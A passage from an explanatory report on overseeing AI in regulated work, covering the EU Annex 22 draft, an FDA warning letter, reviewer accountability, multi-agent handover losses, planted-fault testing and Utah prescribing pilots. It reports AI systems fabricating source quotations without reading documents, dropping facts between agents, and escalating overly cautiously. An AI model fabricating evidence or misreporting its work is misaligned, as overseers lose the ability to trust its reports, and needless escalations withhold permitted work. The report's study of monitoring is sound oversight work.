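A monthly count by site would have given someone reason to ask. The manufacturer now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. The draft also covers this kind of failure, by requiring manufacturers to monitor whether the inputs still match the model's intended use. Having people review outputs one at a time is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model, and the trade in the draft makes sense only if somebody also examines the outputs together.

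#### Whether to ban language models from critical uses

The most disputed part of the draft is its restriction on which models may be used. The draft covers only models that no longer learn in use and that always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", even with a human check. They are acceptable in other uses if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

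The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments on the draft (EMA, 2026). At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked the agency to allow generative AI in critical uses under a strong risk-based framework. It took no position. Its drafting group then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the group reviewed it in private on the second.

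The agency's questions for the experts show where it has doubts. It asked how reliably safeguards can stop fabricated data, how a failed safeguard should trigger escalation, and how a manufacturer can keep control when the supplier runs the model. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

The ban is reasonable. If a model can answer the same question differently tomorrow, passing a test once is weaker evidence that it will pass again. A supplier may also replace the model behind an online service, and the manufacturer is then using a product that the earlier tests did not cover. Fabricated values also tend to look plausible, which makes them hard for a tired reviewer to catch.

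One argument against the ban is that a consistent model isn't necessarily accurate, since it can miss the same fault every time. Variation between runs can be measured, and human inspectors vary too, so the "no decrease" rule could be applied to language models as it is to other methods. Under the ban, someone also still has to read each batch record, which Agarwal and colleagues estimate takes about three hours, and people make mistakes in long documents.

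Rules for using language models should depend mainly on whether anyone can detect a wrong output before it affects a medicine. If a model extracts a temperature from a batch record and quotes the line, code can confirm that the line exists and a person can compare it with the page in seconds. If the model classifies a contamination incident as harmless, checking the answer means repeating the investigation. The draft excludes both uses when they directly affect quality, which is reasonable for the second but too broad for the first. A better rule would allow language models where an independent check covers every output, and would require the manufacturer to keep the model's version fixed and retest after any change.

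In February the agency expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027. Annex 22 was still a draft in early November, so a manufacturer planning a system now should treat the exclusion as possible but not settled.

### What the FDA faulted in April 2026

On 2 April 2026, the US FDA sent a letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the drug maker that relied on unreviewed AI-written documents. The FDA applied ordinary manufacturing regulations without waiting for special rules on AI. These regulations make a company's quality unit responsible for approving its specifications, procedures and production records, whether a person or an AI drafts them.

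The letter also describes "overreliance" on AI. Inspectors found that the company had sold its products without *process validation*, the work that shows a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the right quality. The company's AI agent had never mentioned this requirement. Proofreading the agent's documents would probably not have exposed the problem, because a document was missing, but a list of legal requirements from a source other than the agent would have exposed it.

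The factory's problems went beyond its use of AI. The inspectors found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The company has stopped making drugs. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit will have to review and clear every output or recommendation.

Earlier FDA warning letters about AI dealt with whether a product was a medical device, according to *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Purolea letter extends the FDA's scrutiny to companies that use AI in their own quality work.

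### Blaming the person nearest the machine

Requiring a person to approve every output does not give that person control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how the human nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The British subpostmasters who had to explain shortfalls wrongly reported by the Horizon system are a severe example.

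Responsibility is often less clearly divided. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

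The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing cause. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had a duty to watch the road, so holding her partly responsible was fair. But people watch poorly when they almost never have to intervene, and only Uber could have designed the job to account for that.

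Before an agency blames a reviewer for a missed fault, it should check four conditions:

| Condition | What the agency should check |
|---|---|
| Time | Did the workload leave enough minutes for each file? |
| Information | Could the reviewer open the original documents and see every unresolved flag? |
| Competence | Had the reviewer shown in tests that they could find faults of this kind? |
| Power to stop | Could the reviewer hold the finding without a manager's permission, and without being penalised for the delay? |

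The agency's figures fail the first check. If it told staff to review all 585 flagged files in their 200 hours, they would have about 20 minutes per file instead of 30. Whoever set that workload would be responsible for some of the resulting misses.

If any of the four conditions was not met, the organisation should be responsible for the consequences. If all four were met and the reviewer signed without opening the file, the reviewer is responsible. The AI Act's list of competence, training, authority and support is close to these conditions but omits time.

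The reviewer's authority to stop a case needs particular attention because reviewers may have it formally but be unable to use it in practice. An agency can compare how often each reviewer holds a case with how often managers reverse the hold. A reviewer who has held none of a thousand cases may have had no reason to, or may have learned that holding one causes trouble.

### Facts lost between AI agents

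Reviewers can also lack information because software dropped it before they opened the case. Developers often split a case among several AI agents, where one collects documents, another researches them and a third decides. Each agent may receive only a summary from the one before.

*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested how dividing work among agents affects compliance with a bank's rules on checking customers. The study used 100 variants of five cases, such as a customer whose name resembled one on a sanctions list. For each case, a bank policy fixed when the agent had to escalate and when it must not. Two models handled the cases as a single agent, as a chain of three agents, and as a coordinator that gave tasks to assistants. The table shows how many relevant facts the agents found and then lost in cases where the split arrangements required a fact to pass through two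 handovers.

| Model | Single agent | Chain of three | Coordinator and assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros follow from the design, since it never hands anything over. The difference between the models is more informative because it suggests that better models write better summaries. But gpt-4.1-mini also searched less well when the work was split. It found at least one relevant fact in 34 of about 100 cases when it worked alone, 25 in the chain and 16 as a coordinator with assistants. Splitting the work hurt this model more through weaker searching than through facts lost in handovers. Qwen found facts in more cases when the work was split, with 27 in either arrangement compared with 18 alone.

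Facts left out of reports caused both missed escalations and unnecessary ones. In one case, a customer's company had a hidden owner whom the bank needed to check against its lists. When Qwen's assistants left the owner out of their report, the coordinator failed to escalate. In another, a customer shared a name with a politician but had a different date of birth and nationality. When the report omitted those differences, the coordinator escalated an innocent customer. An agency that tells its agents to pass on every suspicious fact would prevent only the first kind of error.

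These results are a warning rather than a measurement of current systems, because neither model is among the strongest of late 2026 and the counts are small. The agents handled only 8 of 596 cases fully correctly, and many runs reached the 25-step limit. Li and Wang did not test whether better summary instructions would prevent the losses.

Even a low rate of loss adds up over a long chain. If each handover loses 3% of flags, five handovers lose

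$$1 - 0.97^5 \approx 14\%.$$

Of the 90 truly faulty files that the detector flagged in the earlier example, about 13 would reach the end looking clean.

#### Keeping flags out of the summaries

Li and Wang propose fixed rules for what a summary must contain. The agency can go further and keep the flags out of the summaries altogether, in a record that agents can add to but cannot edit. The conflict over 14 April might appear there as:

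| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flag | F-2: the note and the ledger disagree about 14 April |
| Evidence | Inspector's note, page 1; ledger entry for 14 April |
| Facts that may explain it | None yet |
| Raised by | Comparison code, 4 May |
| Status | Open |
| Who may close it | The assigned reviewer, with a written reason |

Code attaches the full record to every handover, and the next agent has to respond to each open flag by its number. Code rejects the handover if any response is missing, and blocks automatic clearance while any flag is open. The field for possible explanations protects the factory by passing on facts in its favour along with the suspicion. These measures can't recover a fact that no agent entered in the record, so the reviewer still needs access to the original documents.

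The surrounding software should also log which agent made each search and decision, as Li and Wang's test environment did, because an agent's own account may be wrong. In their cases, the agent that broke the policy was often not the one that had dropped the fact. Without the log, an investigator would probably correct the last agent in the chain and leave the faulty summary step in place.

The law is unlikely to treat the agents as separate either. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* says that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, splitting a system into modules does not keep it out of the high-risk class. The law firm reads the guidelines as requiring connected agents to be assessed from end to end, with responsibility across the whole system.

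## Testing the workflow and monitoring it in use

A log records what a workflow did with each file, but not which faults the workflow missed. To measure misses, an agency needs files whose faults it already knows. The easiest way to get them is to add *planted faults*, which are gaps, conflicts or anomalies that a tester inserts to see whether the workflow catches them.

The tester copies a sound file, makes one change and writes down the correct route before running the test. Suppose the factory's file for March was complete and sound. A basic plan might have five changes:

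| Planted fault | Correct route | A failing workflow might |
|---|---|---|
| Remove page 2 of the laboratory report | Request the page from the laboratory | Invent a phosphorus value, or clear the file on the other two pollutants |
| Replace a tank photograph with one from another site | Request the original from the inspector | Describe the wrong tank as the factory's |
| Cut the electricity log to 372 of its 744 readings, with a message that the export succeeded | Request a new export | Report half the month's use as the total |
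| Change the electricity bill from 29,800 to 32,800 kWh, so that it no longer matches the log | Refer, keeping both figures | Pick one figure or average them |
| Add a photograph of a covered tank, for a model trained on open ones | Refer the photograph | Give it an ordinary score |

None of these tests should lead to escalation, so the agency also needs a test that should, such as one with evidence of an ongoing release. It should run that test at night, when the deputy is on call. The plan also needs unaltered files, because a workflow that refers everything would pass all five tests in the table.

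The tester then has to confirm that each fault took effect. Kaynar and colleagues made agents' tools fail on purpose, but in 118 of 2,100 runs the planned fault never occurred because the agent never made the call that was due to fail. Counting such runs as catches would overstate how well a workflow detects faults.

### Testing the reviewers as well

If the software flags 95% of planted faults and reviewers uphold 80% of those flags, the whole workflow catches only 76%. Some files with planted faults should therefore reach reviewers, mixed in with their ordinary work.

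Airports have long tested their security officers this way, with a technique called *threat image projection*. While an officer checks X-ray images of passengers' bags, the system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of them. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the system planted it. If it did, the officer examines the bag again without the added image.

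The agency would need the same safeguards. After the reviewer answers, the system should reveal the planted fault and restore the original file, which someone should then read. The software also has to stop any request triggered by a planted fault from reaching the laboratory.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. Officers who caught more planted images also did better at catching real prohibited items that covert testers tried to carry through the checkpoint, so the planted images measure a real skill.

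Scoring an individual reviewer takes many planted faults, however. Buser and colleagues needed between 93 and 189 images per officer, depending on the half-year, before 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them. When a score has consequences for the officer, they recommend at least 80%, which took 159 to 324 images. If the agency has four reviewers and plants faults in 3% of its 400 monthly reviews, each reviewer would see three planted files a month and need almost three years to reach 100. The agency can use the pooled results to judge its review process, but it should not use them to rank its reviewers.

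### Why real faults can be harder to catch

The airport's officers caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. One likely reason is that some planted images look artificial. Officers in an earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Officers may also come to recognise the images. Their catch rate rose over the four years, but the data cannot show how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity.

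Planted faults in case files can be too easy to detect as well. If a tester removes page 2, the footer on the remaining page still reads "page 1 of 2", whereas a laboratory that never tested phosphorus may issue a complete one-page report. Changing only one of two linked figures leaves a mismatch that a careful forger would avoid by changing both. Testers also tend to plant faults they have already written rules for. In the earlier experiment with altered network dossiers, the program that caught all 24 had rules for exactly those defects.

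The agency can make its tests harder by reusing real cases, with each file restored to its state before anyone discovered the fault. Someone who has not seen the rules should design some of the other faults. The agency could also copy the airport's covert tests by having a cooperative factory submit a false ledger. When nearly everyone catches a planted fault, the agency should replace it.

### How many planted faults are enough

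The calculation used earlier to check the limit for cleared files also works for planted faults. If the workflow misses a share $p$ of them, the chance that it catches all $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the miss rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

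| Planted faults, all caught | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Catching all 60 planted faults shows only that the miss rate for planted faults is probably below 5%. Missing one of the 60 raises that limit to 7.7%. If real faults are missed twice as often as planted ones, catching all 60 supports a limit of only about 10% for real faults.

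The limit also applies to the mixture of faults tested. Sixty faults spread evenly over the five kinds in the plan give only 12 of each, and catching all 12 of one kind still leaves a limit of 22% for that kind. Testing 60 of each takes 300 files. Software can process those overnight, but reviewers who spend half an hour on each would need 150 hours, three-quarters of the agency's monthly review time. Most test files should therefore go through the software only, and a smaller number should also go to reviewers.

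The rule assumes that the tests are independent. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested AI agents that read values from the datasheets of electronic components. A detector of suspicious runs raised no false alarms in 207 clean runs, which would put the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 1.4%. But the runs repeated the same 25 questions with three models. Counting each combination of question and model once raises the limit to 4.0%, and counting only the questions raises it to about 11%. Similarly, 60 copies of one factory's file with the same page missing are much closer to one test than to 60.

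Repeating a test can still show whether a result is stable. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, but succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of the tasks. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on 11%. A workflow built on a model like that might catch a missing page in one run and overlook it in the next. The agency should run each planted file several times and record how often the workflow catches the fault, but count files rather than runs when it calculates the limit.

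### Grading the results

An agent's closing message is a poor guide to whether it did the job. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. They therefore had code inspect the final state of the records, including any changes that the agent should not have made. For the missing page, the agency's code might check that:

- a request for page 2 is addressed to the laboratory;
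- the phosphorus result has the status "not obtained";
- the system has recorded no finding on phosphorus;
- no other file has changed.

The code should also check that the flag names the planted fault. If the workflow misses the swapped photograph but refers the file because of an unrelated oddity in the ledger, the referral is correct only by chance.

Some outputs, such as written explanations, are hard to grade with code, so many developers use another AI model to grade them. How well this works depends on what the model has to judge. Kaynar and colleagues had two models grade the same 216 runs. The models agreed on 67% of runs when sorting them into behavioural categories, such as "retry loop" or "drift", and on 94% when comparing the final answer with the known truth and classifying it as correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

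Some agreement occurs by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each grader assigned its labels at random, in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two models scored 0.58 on the behavioural categories and 0.91 when they had the truth to compare with. An agency should therefore give an AI grader the correct answer and a few clearly separate outcomes to choose from.

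Two models from the same developer, like these, may make the same mistakes, so a person should also grade a sample. High overall agreement can hide a serious weakness when most runs are sound. Ye and Lin had a person check a program that diagnoses faulty runs. The program's results matched the person's judgement on 24 of 27 runs, but it identified only 3 of the 6 runs that the person considered problematic. Test reports should therefore give misses and false alarms separately.

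### Right answers from a broken process

A model can give the right answer without having read the evidence. Ye and Lin, who work for the chip maker Infineon, saw this while choosing a model for an internal service. On one server, a setting meant to keep answers in a fixed format also stopped the model from calling any tools. The model never opened the datasheet but still gave correct values, along with invented source text. A test that only compared values with the datasheet passed every answer. A person discovered the problem by reading the log of tool calls.

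In the agency's work, a model might take the chemical oxygen demand from the factory's own monthly summary without opening the laboratory report. Its answers would be correct only in months when the summary was accurate.

Ye and Lin built a detector that uses only the log. It flags a correct answer if the model never navigated the datasheet, or navigated it but never searched the text or extracted a table. They then created 50 faulty runs by removing one of these groups of tools and supplying a correct value. The detector caught all 50, but it was bound to, because its rules check for the use of those tools. It also raised no false alarms in the 207 clean runs, which is better evidence and shows that using the rules adds little unnecessary review.

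The detector fails when the model uses the right tools on the wrong document. In another 100 runs, the tools worked but returned either nothing or the datasheet of a different component. The model gave an answer in only 8 of these runs and was wrong in all 8. In 6 of them, it had read the wrong datasheet correctly. Checking quotations helped, because none of the 11 quotations that models recorded from the wrong datasheet appeared in the right one. As a simpler additional check, the agency can log the permit number of every document the model opens and compare it with the one for the case.

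Infineon's live service uses different rules from those in the test, so the test results do not apply to it. An agency should test the exact version it runs.

### What to watch once the workflow is live

Planted faults test the problems that somebody thought of. Once the workflow handles real cases, the agency also needs a few regular measurements:

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
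| Referral rate (share of files sent to a reviewer) | A sudden fall | Someone raised the threshold, or a check stopped running |
| | A sudden rise | A new form or camera makes sound files look odd |
| Override rate (share of flags that reviewers dismiss) | Close to zero | Reviewers accept flags without reading the file |
| | Close to 100% | The flags have become useless, and reviewers may stop looking |
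| Age of open cases | The oldest cases keep getting older while the average stays steady | Reviewers take the easy cases first |
| Faults in a random sample of cleared files | More than the limit allows | The workflow is missing faults |

The agency has to work out what is normal before it can recognise a warning sign. In the earlier example of 10,000 files, 495 of the 585 flags were false, so careful reviewers would override about 85% of all flags. An override rate of 30% would probably mean that reviewers were upholding false flags, even though it might look better. Monthly counts also vary by chance. If the average is 585 flags a month, chance alone could explain a count between about 540 and 630.

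Early figures from a Utah programme show how easily people can misread such rates. Since early 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled renewals of common prescriptions there. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the cases that the first did not approve, and the company's data show that at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

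The 97% figure is weak evidence because, if each physician objected to 9% of renewals at random, more than 99% would still have approval from at least one of the two. In a more informative comparison from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

Physicians also judged 31% of the system's clinical escalations overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. This would save physicians time by reducing needless escalations, but it could also let through renewals that should have been stopped. Anyone making this change should rerun the planted faults before putting it into use.

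### Why cleared files need a random sample

The referral rate, the override rate and the age of open cases do not measure faults in files that the software cleared. Suppose factories find a new way to falsify ledgers, and the software flags none of the 50 extra faulty files this produces each month. The agency still gets 585 flags, reviewers still dismiss 85% of them, and the queue does not grow. But the number of faulty files among the 9,415 cleared rises from 10 to 60.

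The agency can detect the change only by investigating cleared files. If it investigates 50 a month, chosen at random, it will have checked 600 after a year. It would expect to find 0.6 faults among them at the old fault rate and 3.8 at the new one. A reasonable rule is to raise an alarm at three faults. This would produce a false alarm in about 3% of years at the old rate and detect the change in 73% of years at the new one.

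With 200 investigations a month, the agency would reach the same point in three months instead of a year, but the investigations would take at least half of its review capacity. It could start with 50 a month and increase the number after any fault or change in the software or the kind of factory. Code should choose the files, because reviewers might avoid the thick ones. The investigators also need evidence from outside the file, such as the water company's records.

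### Loosening oversight in Utah

Organisations often start by reviewing everything and then review less as confidence grows. Utah began such an experiment on 5 October 2026, when the company Nolla Health launched an AI system that issues first prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of three stages:

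1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

Reports of the Utah pilot differ on some details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving the first prescriptions and weekly sampling in the third stage. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers about 500 further patients.

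If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 3%. If they found none in 500 cases, it would be about 0.6%. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm an error can do. It may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but it is more than twice the environmental agency's limit of 0.25%. In Utah's prescription-renewal programme, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no errors, the upper limits for the two stages would be about 1.2% and 0.3%.

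In a blog post quoted by ABC News, Nolla said that to advance at each step it must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. If agreement is measured on one decision for each of the first 100 patients, the system could pass with five disagreements, and its true disagreement rate could then be as high as 10%. The test would only roughly separate systems that meet the target from those that don't. A system with a true disagreement rate of 8% would pass about 18% of the time, while one with a rate of 4% would fail about 21% of the time. The absence of serious adverse events among 100 patients would also be weak evidence of safety, because a treatment that seriously harmed 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of seriously harming none of the first 100.

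Still, the design is sensible. It ties each step to results as well as time, and it starts with a low-risk treatment. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company's safety measures are binding, and the state's permission is not an endorsement. The random sample in the third stage matters most in the long run, because patients may never report a treatment that was merely wrong for them.

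Checking a fixed percentage of cases is less likely to catch errors when there are few cases. Suppose the system starts making errors in 2% of prescriptions. If it issues 1,000 a month, a 10% sample has an 87% chance of including at least one error. If it issues 100 a month, the chance is only 18%. The environmental agency should therefore set a minimum number of cleared files to check each month, whatever the volume.

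It should also decide in advance which results would bring back full review, such as one serious missed violation or three faults in a year's sample. The count of error-free cases should restart with a new model, a new threshold or a new type of factory, because 500 error-free cases with the old system are weak evidence of how a changed system will perform.
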